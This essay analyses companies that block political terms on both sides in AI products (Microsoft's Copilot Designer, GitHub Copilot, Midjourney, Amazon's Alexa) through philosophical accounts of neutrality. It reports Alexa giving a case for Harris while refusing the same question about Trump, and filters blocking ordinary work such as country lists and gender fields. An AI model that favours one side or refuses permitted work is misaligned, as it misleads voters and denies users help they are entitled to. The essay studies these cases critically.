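# Blocking political terms on both sides: neutrality and its costs

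## What symmetric blocking is and where it has been used

Symmetric blocking means refusing the terms, names or topics of opposing political sides under one rule, so that a product serves neither side. The standard example comes from the American dispute over abortion, whose two sides call themselves "pro-choice" and "pro-life". Blocking only one of those labels in an image generator favours a side, whatever its makers intended, but blocking both does not obviously favour anyone. Microsoft and Midjourney, a small image-generation company, each adopted such a block in March 2024, within about a week of each other and shortly after bad publicity.

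Symmetric blocking can look like even treatment, since no side gets anything its opponents lack. It can also look like suppression of both sides, since people on either side, and people on neither, lose the use of the tool. Which description fits depends partly on what the company blocks, how and why.

### Words, names, topics and uses

A company can restrict political content by word, name, topic or use. It can block any request that contains a given term, as Microsoft did with "pro choice" in its image generator, or requests about a particular person, as Midjourney did with Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A topic rule covers a subject however the user phrases the request, as Google does when it restricts its Gemini chatbot on election questions. A rule about use allows the words and faces but forbids a purpose. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* prohibit images made "for political campaigns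 or to try to influence the outcome of an election", and OpenAI limits campaigning with its services but lets campaigns use them to draft internal memos and summarise research.

Each level blocks different requests that it isn't aimed at. A word rule stops campaigners, but also a teacher who wants a picture for a lesson on the abortion debate. A name rule stops cartoons as well as forged photographs. A topic rule blocks even more, because a voter's factual question falls under the same heading as a request for propaganda. A use rule spares most of these people, but the software can seldom detect what someone will do with a picture, so enforcement depends on what users say about themselves and on later complaints.

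### Blocklists, classifiers and trained refusals

The simplest tool for blocking terms is a blocklist, a fixed list of words or phrases. When a program finds one of them in a request or an output, it either blocks the text and returns a standard notice or strikes out the word. The AI model behind the product has no part in the outcome. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) describes a blocklist in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on the language model GPT-2. A small function used find-and-replace to turn any word on a list of 114 into asterisks, but the list omitted "goddamned". Making a list longer does not make it less arbitrary. Another project screened for hate speech with a list of about 5.76 million words and phrases, many of them close to gibberish, according to the same paper.

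A blocklist matches words without regard to context, so it flags a slur, a quotation of the slur and a court report about it alike. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives sample sentences from a standard language benchmark that contain words from commonly used blocklists. In one, someone questions another person's conclusion that gays and lesbians lack sufficient political power, given that "the speaker is openly gay". In another, a man reportedly calls a woman a "terrorist" when they first meet. A few of the samples are vile, but a word list cannot separate them from the rest.

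People also reuse blocklists for new purposes. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a very large collection of web pages for training language models. C4's makers had removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally used to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter would remove a page about sex-discrimination law along with pornography. This is usually called overblocking, which means stopping legitimate requests or material along with the harmful kind that a rule targets.

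Unlike a blocklist, a classifier is a second model, trained on examples that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. It scores the whole request, for hate or violence for example, and the product declines any request that scores above a threshold the company chooses. The words around a term affect the score, so a classifier can pass a history question and stop a threat even when both contain the same noun. It can also misjudge either one, and its mistakes are harder to predict than a blocklist's. Anyone who obtains a blocklist can read it and dispute its entries, but the equivalent decisions in a classifier are spread across thousands of labelled examples and the threshold.

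A trained refusal comes from the model itself rather than from a separate filter. The developer rewards some replies and penalises others during training, so that the model learns to decline certain requests in its own words. The result can change with the phrasing of the request, and sometimes between two identical attempts. Companies can also require refusals through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

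Users usually cannot tell which of these mechanisms stopped them. The wording of the notice is often the only clue, and it is a weak one because a company can write a canned message in any voice.

### Copilot Designer and the abortion labels

Copilot Designer was Microsoft's image generator, and it ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft who did not work on the product, tested it for weaknesses in his spare time. According to his letters and posts, collected as *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), he publicly urged OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3 in December 2023, then deleted the post after Microsoft's legal department demanded it. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. On 14 February he wrote on an internal Microsoft channel that, for the prompt "pro choice", the product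 "routinely generates images that are insensitive or outright alarming", but he did not mention "pro life" in that post.

On 6 March Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator. The broadcaster CNBC then reported, as quoted by Stuff (2024), "demons and monsters alongside terminology related to abortion rights", among other things. By 8 March, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), Microsoft was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that it also blocked the misspelling "pro choce". When Stuff tried the prompts, the image generator refused them.

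Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports the most useful test. It requested images of "a pro choice person" and "a pro life person" and got the same notice both times, which said that some words might be automatically blocked and that "Sometimes even safe content can be blocked by mistake." When CNBC asked for an image of children playing assassins with assault rifles, Copilot instead replied in the first person and appealed to "my ethical principles". The abortion labels seem to have triggered a word list, while the rifle request seems to have triggered a trained refusal or an imitation of one. Microsoft had also begun warning users that they could lose access after repeated violations, so a person who kept trying a political label risked suspension.

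Microsoft's stated reason was safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was adding controls to "further strengthen our safety filters and mitigate misuse of the system". The spokesperson did not mention balance between the two camps in that statement, and "four twenty" belongs to neither. Microsoft may have blocked both "pro choice" and "pro life" because both produced gruesome pictures. The Decoder's wording supports this explanation, though only at second hand, by attributing the disturbing images to all three prompts. It is also possible that "pro choice" was the problem and somebody added "pro life" so that the company would not seem to have silenced one camp. Microsoft's statement is consistent with either explanation, so citing this case as a company choosing neutrality goes beyond what the company said.

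The block also did not fix the fault Jones had complained about. "Pro choice" is a harmless request, and the model added the demons. Jones had told the regulator that the product added harmful content to other benign prompts too, and that "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised woman. Blocking a phrase stops the request but leaves the association in the model. Jones had asked for much more than a word list. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was fixed or, failing that, to add prominent warnings and a mature rating in the Android app store. He had also written in December that adding content filters to a dangerous model after training was not sufficient. After the change, CNBC could still generate car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces.

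The press reports follow the block no further than March 2024. Whether Microsoft lifted it, or replaced it with something less crude, is unclear.

### GitHub Copilot's 1,170 words

GitHub Copilot, a different product despite the shared name, suggests computer code while a programmer types. It is made by GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it had a list of 1,170 forbidden words. NYU's *Banned* reports that the list included offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". The list applied both to what the programmer typed and to Copilot's own suggestions.

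GitHub did not store the list in plain text. The product contained a hash of each word, which is a string of characters that a mathematical function computes from the word and that nobody can simply reverse. The software hashed the words it processed and checked them against the stored hashes. An outsider who wanted to know what was on the list had to hash likely words and see which ones matched. A programmer whose suggestions suddenly stopped had no practical way to learn that a blocked word was the cause, or which word it was.

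Blocking country names could affect code that had nothing to do with politics, such as the country menus in many web forms. Because the list applied to Copilot's output, a suggestion that listed the world's states in alphabetical order would fail at Israel. Blocking "Palestine" as well made the rule symmetric, but it didn't help a programmer who just wanted a working menu.

The list may also not have been very symmetric. "Israel" and "Palestine" are an obvious pair, but "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" are all on the left, at least in American usage, and NYU's account names no counterpart from the right. That account gives only a sample, so the full list may have been more balanced. But the sample seems to be a set of words that somebody thought might cause trouble, chosen without trying to balance them.

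Dolan-Gavitt guessed at a similar motive. He thought some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect anyone from offensive text, and suggested that, altruism aside, no company wants to be in "the next viral thread about AI gone awry". He called the method "really just a list of bad words". His is an informed outsider's view, and NYU's account does not include GitHub's own reasons for the political entries.

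Users continued to make similar complaints. In a discussion thread titled *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, one reported that Copilot stopped working on code containing "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because GitHub had not documented it. Another, who worked in the fashion industry, objected that age and gender are basic categories in the industry's data and "entirely apolitical". GitHub did not reply to these reports, and they do not establish that the 2021 list was still the cause.

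GitHub has described the filters that replaced the list. Salva, writing as GitHub's vice president of product in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, describes tests that sort prompts by category: hate speech, sexual content, violence and signs of self-harm. Another test checks relevance, because GitHub does not want Copilot to answer questions unrelated to software. This test excludes political argument along with nearly everything else except programming, so it does not need to name a country or a party. GitHub's *Application card* for the current suggestion feature also lists content filters for harmful or offensive material, and a system prompt that requires a refusal when a request may breach the company's guidelines. Neither document mentions a list of political words or gives a date for the old list's removal.

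### Midjourney and the 2024 candidates

Of the three companies, Midjourney gave the fullest explanation, mostly because its chief executive, David Holz, discusses his thinking openly with customers. The company runs a popular image generator through the chat platform Discord, where Holz holds weekly question sessions. Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season* reported that Holz told one of these sessions in early 2024 that the company was close to banning images of Biden and Trump for the next twelve months. He acknowledged the appeal of such images, saying, "I know it's fun to make Trump pictures — I make Trump pictures".

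Midjourney began blocking images of Biden and Trump in March. *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (O'Brien, 2024) describes tests by the Associated Press on March 13. A request for "Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach" produced the warning "Banned Prompt Detected", and a second attempt triggered an "abuse alert". Less than a week earlier, users had been making pictures of Biden eating ice cream and Trump in a tiny electric car. Some complained that nobody had properly told them about the change.

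Holz gave differing reasons that day. He said the clampdown was a temporary measure to make the tool harder to abuse, and that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit". But he also said that he did not really care about political speech, which was not what Midjourney was for, and that he did not want to spend all his time policing it. The company's website listed 11 employees, and its Discord group had more than 19 million members. So few staff could hardly have judged political pictures one at a time, while banning two names took almost no judgement.

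There was also outside pressure. Earlier that month the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a watchdog group, had published tests of four image generators in which 41 per cent of attempts produced election disinformation. Midjourney did worst, at 65 per cent. It was also the only maker of a leading image generator that had not joined a voluntary industry agreement, signed in February, against deepfakes meant to trick voters. The block therefore addressed a documented harm, which makes this case stronger than GitHub's. Holz had modest hopes for it. He said people who really want deepfakes would find other systems that made them better. Filters also miss some requests. In a later round of tests, CCDH found that half of its attempts involving Biden and Trump still produced misleading images.

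The same company had earlier imposed a one-sided rule, limiting satire of Chinese politics with no equivalent limit for any other side. In a remark from the Washington Post quoted by the blogger Boucher, Holz explained, "We just want to minimize drama". Access for people in China mattered more to him than other users' ability to make satire. His stated preferences had hardly changed by the time of the American election, when the same wish to avoid trouble led to a two-sided rule. The most likely explanation for the difference is where the complaints would come from.

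Midjourney's block on the names was still in force in mid-2024. DIYPhotography's *Midjourney thinks Donald Trump is still the US president* notes that the company then attributed the block to a community vote for the election season. It is not clear when the block ended. Midjourney's current guidelines forbid campaign images and attempts to sway an election, so they restrict how images are used rather than which names users can enter.

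### The motives behind the blocks

Avoiding harm is the best-documented motive. Microsoft stated it explicitly, and Holz spoke of abuse. Holz also openly cited saving effort. The bluntness of the Microsoft and GitHub blocks is consistent with that motive, although neither company is on record as giving it. Fear of being accused of bias has the least support in these cases, although it is the motive an observer is most likely to assume for a rule that blocks both sides. Dolan-Gavitt inferred a fear of embarrassment, and Nover, in *Midjourney quiets down politics*, concluded that the company "would rather avoid the drama", but both of these motives are broader than fear of a bias accusation. The companies' silence does not rule out that fear, because admitting to it would invite the accusation.

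The justification a block needs depends on its motive. A block meant to prevent harm needs evidence of harm for each term it covers. That evidence is fairly strong for the names of Biden and Trump, fairly strong for "pro choice" only because the model was faulty, and inadequate for "Israel" in a list of countries. If the purpose is to save effort, the company has to weigh the effort it saves against what users lose, and it matters little whether the losses fall evenly. Symmetry itself helps justify a block only when the company blocks the second term to be fair to people who use the first.

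## Meanings of neutrality and the argument for banning both sides

A company that blocks both sides to be fair relies on some idea of neutrality, a word philosophers use in several senses. Most of them ask whether a state may favour one religion or one idea of the good life over others. Patten writes in *Liberal Neutrality* that the ideal of a neutral state flourished briefly in the 1970s and 1980s and has since lost support even among liberals. The distinctions from that debate are still useful, because a block can be neutral in one sense and partial in another.

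### Procedure, aim and effect

The standard distinctions come from the philosopher John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993). For Rawls, a procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. For a product, procedural neutrality means applying the same rule in the same way to everyone. This is a little weaker than Rawls's definition, since a company can apply a rule consistently without being able to justify it.

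A state has neutrality of aim when it does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", in Rawls's words, which Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) quote in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. A comprehensive doctrine is a general view of life and of right and wrong, such as a religion. A company has neutrality of aim when it does nothing intended to favor or promote a particular party or cause. A policy has neutrality of effect only if it helps or hinders every side equally, whatever anyone intended.

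As Klosko points out in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory of justice, but not neutrality of procedure or effect. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier and others harder. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state, for example, will die out in a free society. Rawls did not think this was unjust to its believers, as long as the conditions under which doctrines gain or lose followers are themselves just.

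Suppose an image generator blocks the names of both candidates for mayor of a small city. The incumbent has a paid designer and an archive of photographs, while the challenger has a few volunteers who have been making leaflets with the generator. The company applies one rule to both names, so the block is procedurally neutral. The company also has no preference about who wins, so the block is neutral in aim. But the challenger loses the leaflets while the incumbent loses almost nothing, so the block is not neutral in effect. This would be true even if both camps had been sending the same number of requests, and the words in a matched pair can themselves add to the imbalance. By Rawls's reasoning, the unequal result does not by itself make the company unfair. However, the company cannot claim that the block left the contest unchanged.

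### Raz on helping and hindering

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used a stricter definition of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Iwasa quotes at length in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010). To be neutral between two parties, you must be able to affect how they fare, you must help or hinder them equally, and you must act as you do because it affects them equally. Raz called this principled neutrality. If you affect both parties equally but act for some other reason, he called it by-product neutrality.

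Few of the known blocks would count as principled. If Microsoft blocked "pro choice" and "pro life" because each produced gruesome pictures, any equality between the two sides was a by-product. The same is true of Midjourney's block on Biden and Trump, to the extent that David Holz wanted to save his staff work. Such equality can still be worth having, but it can't be relied on to last, because a company that isn't aiming for equal effects has no reason to correct a block if its effects are unequal.

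Iwasa prefers Raz's notion and dismisses the looser one in Rawls as "no more than rhetoric". That seems too harsh, because neutrality of aim forbids a company to block only the candidate its executives dislike, and a company can obey that restraint.

Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues use this to argue that developers can approximate neutrality even if complete neutrality is impossible. Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because degrees of neutrality make sense once there is an agreed way to measure help and hindrance, and Iwasa's doubt is largely about whether there is one. In simple cases, there often is such a measure. If only the weaker candidate depends on the tool, blocking both candidates' names for the last week of a campaign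 departs less from neutrality than blocking them for a year.

Iwasa supports the pessimistic view with some arithmetic. Suppose people want different amounts of a good, and the state has to choose one amount. If A wants −4 and B wants 6, then 1 is a neutral choice, because it is 5 away from each. If C wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa says the state could come close to neutrality by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. The distances are then 1,004, 994 and 999, which are nearly equal in proportion. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served person is now 10, up from 5 at a supply of 1. Supplying 1,000 therefore treats people more evenly only if evenness is measured by ratios rather than differences.

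Symmetric blocking is much like the supply of 1,000 in that it leaves everyone who asks about equally far from what they wanted. That is a strange thing to want from a policy unless silence has some other merit.

### The argument for silence

The best case for such a merit runs as follows. The operator here is the company that runs the product.

1. The operator should not favour a political side.
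2. Any substantive answer to a political request risks favouring one.
3. Silence on both sides favours neither.
4. So silence on both sides is the fair choice.

Rawls gives little support to the premise that an operator should not favour a side. His duty of public reason requires people to defend their positions on constitutional fundamentals with reasons that citizens of any faith could accept, but it applies mainly to judges, officials and candidates, whom citizens are expected to hold to it. He exempts civil society and "media of any kind", where he wants full and open discussion. A chatbot or an image generator would seem to be exempt too.

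Fisher and colleagues hold that the principles behind state neutrality also apply to private developers, because neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, reasonable people disagree, and products serving the public resemble the press or a university. On the other side, they note that companies have free-speech rights and that many users prefer a model that shares their opinions. A party that builds a chatbot to promote its own candidates wrongs nobody by being partial, as long as users know whose chatbot it is. The case for applying these principles is much stronger for a general-purpose product whose maker presents it as impartial, because the maker has then promised impartiality.

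Answering political questions does carry a risk of partiality, but this supports banning both sides less than it may seem to. Fisher and colleagues point out that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, since a moderate position is also a position. Even a bare fact can seem partial. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that schools now get 30 per cent, the reader may take the figure as an endorsement. Language models also generate answers partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided reply.

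This shows that answers carry some risk, but the amount varies widely. "Why should I vote for this candidate?" is much more likely to invite advocacy than "When do the polls close?" If any risk justified silence, an operator would have to stop answering questions about taxes, hospitals and the weather. The operator has to compare the risk of answering with the risk of saying nothing. The argument for banning both sides leaves out this comparison because it rests on the assumption that silence carries no risk.

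### Whether silence favours the stronger side

Fisher and colleagues reject that assumption, holding that taking no position implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger. The classic illustration, which Raz borrowed from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, involves two children who each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. He knows that if he stays out of it, the older and more resourceful child will win. The younger child may well doubt that his refusal is neutral.

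People who use the example against silence tend to leave out Montefiore's further point that the older child would also win if the father helped both equally. The problem therefore comes from treating unequal parties equally, and it applies as much to an operator that answers both sides as to one that answers neither. A critic who claims that silence in particular favours the stronger side has to show that silence harms the weaker side more.

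Blocking both sides can favor one of them, as with the challenger's leaflets. It can also protect the status quo. In a referendum on a new voting system, everyone already knows roughly how the old system works, so the reformers have more to explain and lose more when a tool blocks the topic. But if a rich campaign has the staff to make thousands of pictures a day with an image generator and its rival does not, a block on both takes more from the rich one. Which side loses more depends on who was using the tool and what other resources they had.

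Defenders of silence can reply, without relying on such facts, that an operator is responsible only for what it adds to a contest, and that silence adds nothing. The father did not make the older child strong, and Microsoft did not create the balance of forces in American abortion politics. Raz's account gives this reply some support, because he held that neutrality does not govern acts that neither help nor hinder anyone.

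Raz's example is Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no relations with either country, but it could have offered both a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay was not neutral until it began to supply the country that lacked it. In the ordinary sense, Raz observed, Uruguay would have broken its neutrality by starting those supplies during the war. Iwasa concludes that helping and not helping can each be neutral or not, and that neutrality is therefore an illusion. The passage Iwasa quotes reads more naturally as a defence of the ordinary distinction between hindering someone and merely not helping them.

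The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski offered a way to draw that distinction. In a passage that Iwasa also quotes, he argued that countries go to war with rational expectations about who will supply them, and that a third country hinders one of them only if it upsets those expectations. Iwasa rightly objects that people in the same circumstances can reasonably expect different things, so expectations will not always settle which course is neutral, though they do in some cases.

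People don't expect a programming assistant to help with a campaign speech, so GitHub takes nothing from either party by limiting Copilot to software. But Midjourney's users had been making pictures of Biden and Trump until shortly before the block, so the block was something the company added. The claim that an operator is responsible only for what it adds is therefore a much stronger defense of products that never dealt with politics than of general products that withdraw in the middle of a campaign.

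Raz also distinguished comprehensive neutrality, which means helping or hindering the parties equally in everything relevant to their conflict, from narrow neutrality, which covers only the things they would not want if there were no conflict. A country breaks narrow neutrality by sending weapons to one side, but not by continuing to sell it food, although the food is useful in war. Campaign posters are like the weapons, while a picture for a lesson or an explanation of what a candidate's tax plan would do is closer to the food. An operator that wanted only to stay out of the conflict could withhold posters from both sides and continue to supply the rest, but a block on words or names withholds the rest too.

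The argument for silence also depends on using "favour" in two senses. If favouring a side means intending to help it, operators of general products probably should avoid favouring either side, and silence on both sides meets that standard. But an honest attempt to answer both sides meets it too, so silence has no advantage. If favouring a side means leaving it better placed, answering and silence both risk doing so. No single meaning makes all the premises true and also makes silence better than answering.

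The argument also has a gap between neutrality and fairness. Raz warned against "the confused notion that to act neutrally is to act fairly", using the quarrelling children as his example. An operator that achieved perfect neutrality by staying silent would still have to show that its silence was fair to the people it refused.

### The levelling-down objection

Blocking terms on both sides makes people equal by taking something away. The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of equality in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, where he raised the levelling-down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose that some people can see and others are blind. If everyone who could see lost their sight, the inequality would disappear. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that this would be better in one respect, although some people would be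 much worse off and nobody would be better off. Parfit expected many people to find that hard to believe.

The levelling down objection does not apply to every reason for caring about equality. Someone may object to an inequality only because of how it came about, for instance because an official gave one applicant a permit and refused an identical applicant out of spite. That person objects to what the official did and need not think that a more equal state of affairs is better for its own sake. Parfit also described a view he called priority, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who holds that view will often want to move resources from rich to poor but sees no point in a loss that benefits nobody.

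Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell brought the objection into computer science in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). Developers often measure a system's fairness by the gap in its performance between demographic groups, and then adjust the system to shrink the gap. A screening program might find 90 per cent of cancers in one group of patients and 70 per cent in another. The developer could close the gap by improving detection in the second group, but that may require better data and a lot of time. It is much easier to make the program miss more cancers in the first group. Both changes score equally well on the usual fairness measures. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell found that many methods in the field level down in this way, and that developers seldom report it or try to justify it. They proposed setting a minimum level of performance that a system must reach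 for every group, so that developers have to level up.

A symmetric block fits this pattern closely. If a company measures political fairness only by the difference in how often its product refuses each side, it can get a perfect score by refusing everyone. Requiring a minimum level of help for each side would rule that out. The analogy is limited, though, because a missed cancer seriously harms the patient and benefits no one else, whereas being refused a picture of a politician is usually a small loss, and the picture may have been a forgery.

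Egalitarians can reply to Parfit that levelling down is better in one respect but much worse overall, since most of them care about other things besides equality, and none of them recommends blinding anybody. The American philosopher Larry Temkin went further and attacked the assumption behind the objection, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He asked his readers to imagine an afterlife in which the worst sinners fare better than the saints. Many people feel that this would be bad in some way, even if changing it would benefit nobody. If desert can matter in this way, then perhaps equality can too.

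This seems a good answer to the claim that levelling down has no merit. It is much less help to a company defending a block, which can then count equal treatment as one consideration in the block's favour but still has to show that the equality was worth what its users lost.

### Alexa in September 2024

On 3 September 2024, two months before the American presidential election, a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa declined, saying it could not promote any party or candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, it called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments". The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), which drew on internal company documents, describes the exchange. A Trump spokesman accused Amazon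 of interfering in the election.

Reporters also heard this contrast on several models of Amazon's speakers, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*. Alexa's case for Harris varied between attempts. One answer said she was a woman of colour with a plan to address racial injustice, and another said she would be tough on crime. On the Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, Alexa at first favoured neither candidate, but it did not answer the question either. It gave the date of the 2020 election when asked about Trump, and said it did not know who would win Alaska when asked about Harris.

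The imbalance seems to have come from an outdated block that had covered both sides. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* cites a person familiar with Amazon's later briefing of House Judiciary Committee aides. According to that person, Amazon had written manual overrides, which are fixed replies to particular questions, for Trump and Joe Biden. When Biden withdrew on 21 July and Harris entered the race, nobody added one for her because few users were asking about her. Between that day and 2 September, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times.

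The Washington Post traced the answers about Harris to Info LLM, software that Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. The two explanations are compatible. The new software generated the case for Harris, and there was no override to stop it.

Amazon's changes to Alexa are fairly well established. The Washington Post found in the documents that Amazon workers blocked Alexa from giving reasons to support one candidate over another, and reporters confirmed that Alexa now refused the question about Harris in the same words it used for Trump. Workers also blocked Alexa from answering "Why should I not vote for Donald Trump?", to which it had been offering several reasons. The other details depend on the one unnamed source. That person said Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the video appearing, had the override for Harris in place within two hours, and later added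 overrides for all candidates and some other election prompts. Amazon declined to tell The Washington Post whether Alexa may answer political questions at all.

Amazon had several ways to make the treatment equal, and it chose to refuse both questions. This was levelling down, because people who asked about Harris lost an answer while people who asked about Trump still got none. But few people were affected. If requests had continued at the same rate, the new override would have added 225 refusals to about 14,000, an increase of less than 2 per cent. Nearly all the loss to users had come earlier, from the original overrides, which caused no scandal because they covered both of the expected candidates.

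The levelling-down objection is weaker when we consider the candidates. It applies only where nobody gains, and Trump gained when Alexa stopped promoting Harris, because an election is a contest. Voters in general may also have gained from a campaign with one less arbitrary influence. An egalitarian can add that Amazon was wrong to treat two candidates differently for no good reason, and that the override ended this wrong whether or not it left anyone better informed. Parfit's levelling-down objection does not apply to this argument, because the complaint is about what Amazon did.

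That makes the override defensible as an emergency repair. Amazon could hardly have written a good case for Trump in two hours, and Alexa's record with political facts was poor. The same week, it was still naming Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a candidate after he had dropped out. But this defense gets weaker as the months pass. Amazon told the public that it had designed Alexa to give "accurate, relevant, and helpful information" without preferring any party. Refusing both questions avoids showing a preference but doesn't give users the information. A reply that set out each candidate's main promises, with sources, could have informed users without favoring either party.

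### Equal treatment and wrongs to both

Comparing how Amazon or any other operator treats the two sides cannot settle whether it has treated people well. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, which depends on how one person fares relative to another, from noncomparative justice, which depends only on what each person is due. A court that convicts two innocent people and gives them identical sentences treats them equally but wrongs them both, and convicting a third innocent person would not lessen the wrong done to either.

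A refusal from a voice assistant is a far smaller matter, and it often wrongs nobody, since a company doesn't owe its customers a campaign speech. Users have a stronger claim to an answer when they need the information and can't easily get it elsewhere. Fisher and colleagues mention members of a minority group who ask a model what their rights are and get a refusal. If the same product also refuses the group's political opponents when they ask about their own rights, it treats both groups equally but leaves both without the information they need.

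## Why opposing terms are rarely equal in effect

A rule that blocks one term from each side is neutral in effect only if both sides lose equally. That depends on how people use the words, which a company may not check before writing a blocklist.

### What would make two terms a true pair

Blocking two opposing terms affects both sides equally only if each side uses its own term about equally often. Otherwise, the block stops more requests from one side. Identical refusals on Alexa would have had this effect when users asked far more questions about Trump than about Harris.

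For a block to affect both sides equally, the two terms also need equally good substitutes, because a user who can switch to another phrase loses much less than one who can't. The terms need a similar amount of use outside politics, or blocking one will affect more non-political users, such as cooks and programmers. If the terms are people's names, those people need to be similarly well known, since a well-known politician can do without a tool that an unknown one depends on.

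Companies seldom publish how often their users type particular terms, so checking whether real pairs of terms meet these conditions mostly means reasoning from ordinary usage.

"Pro-choice" and "pro-life" come closest to a true pair, since each movement chose its own label and neither label has much use outside the abortion dispute. But their substitutes differ. A supporter of legal abortion can write "abortion rights" or "reproductive rights", which both put the position in favourable terms, while the usual alternative to "pro-life" is "anti-abortion", which describes the position by what it opposes. The imbalance may be reversed in an image generator, because someone who wants a pro-life picture can ask for a baby or an ultrasound scan, while the idea of choice is harder to draw.

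"Israel" and "Palestine" are a much worse pair because they name places rather than political sides. Critics of Israeli policy have to type "Israel" as often as its defenders do, so blocking that word alone affects both sides. Israel is also a member of the United Nations and appears in almost every list of countries, while Palestine has observer status and some lists omit it. A filter that searches for a string of letters will find "Israel" inside "Israeli" but won't find "Palestine" inside "Palestinian", so users could ask about Palestinians but not about Israelis. GitHub Copilot blocked both names but avoided this fault by comparing whole words.

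"Liberal" and "conservative" have other meanings. Cooks use a liberal amount of butter, accountants make conservative estimates, and doctors may try conservative treatment before surgery. In Britain "Conservative" is the name of a party, and in Australia the Liberals are a centre-right party, so a list written for Americans will affect different people abroad. Even in the United States, the people who use a label are not always the people it describes. *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022) recounts that the Republican consultant Frank Luntz encouraged Republicans to describe Democrats with words such as "corrupt", "greed" and "liberal". To the extent that "liberal" is a term of attack, blocking it also limits what conservatives can say.

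An incumbent and a challenger have unequal standing almost by definition. Users can get around a block on the incumbent's name by writing "the mayor" or "the president", while a challenger may have no title to use instead. But the incumbent's name also comes up in questions about laws, budgets and speeches that have nothing to do with the campaign, so the filter probably stops more requests about the incumbent. A count of blocked requests would then suggest that the incumbent had lost more, even though the challenger may be worse off because fewer voters know who the challenger is.

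### Positions outside the pair

Blocking a pair of terms also assumes that a dispute has only two sides. Many people think abortion should be legal early in pregnancy and restricted later, or think it is wrong but don't want the law to forbid it. Neither view has a common short name. People who hold these views often describe them using the familiar labels, as in "a voter who is neither pro-life nor pro-choice", and a filter on either label blocks that request. A committed supporter of one side can often find a synonym, but someone between the sides has to write out the whole position, and an image generator may not turn a long description into anything recognisable.

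WAHLWEISE is a German chatbot that answers questions about the parties' election programmes. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, tested it with 38 policy statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice website. The chatbot's filter blocked one of the statements for every party they asked about. The blocked statement supported keeping the existing German compromise, under which abortion in the first three months is exempt from punishment only after counselling. The filter treated the parties equally, but voters couldn't use the chatbot to find out which of them supported the compromise and which wanted a stricter or looser law.

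If a tool blocks the names of the two leading candidates, a third candidate can gain an advantage, because supporters can still use the tool to make posters for that candidate. The company can remove this advantage by blocking every candidate's name, but that also takes the tool away from the candidates who already had the least publicity.

### Measuring how partisan a phrase is

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured how strongly particular phrases were associated with one party by counting the two- and three-word phrases that Republicans and Democrats used in Congress in 2005. Their main example is the federal tax on the property of people who have died, which conservative opponents named the "death tax". A Republican staffer described training members of Congress to use the name. In 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while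 Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

To rank phrases, Gentzkow and Shapiro used Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which tests whether two groups use a phrase at the same rate. Let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and let R′ and D′ be the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The statistic is then:

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² ÷ ((R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′))

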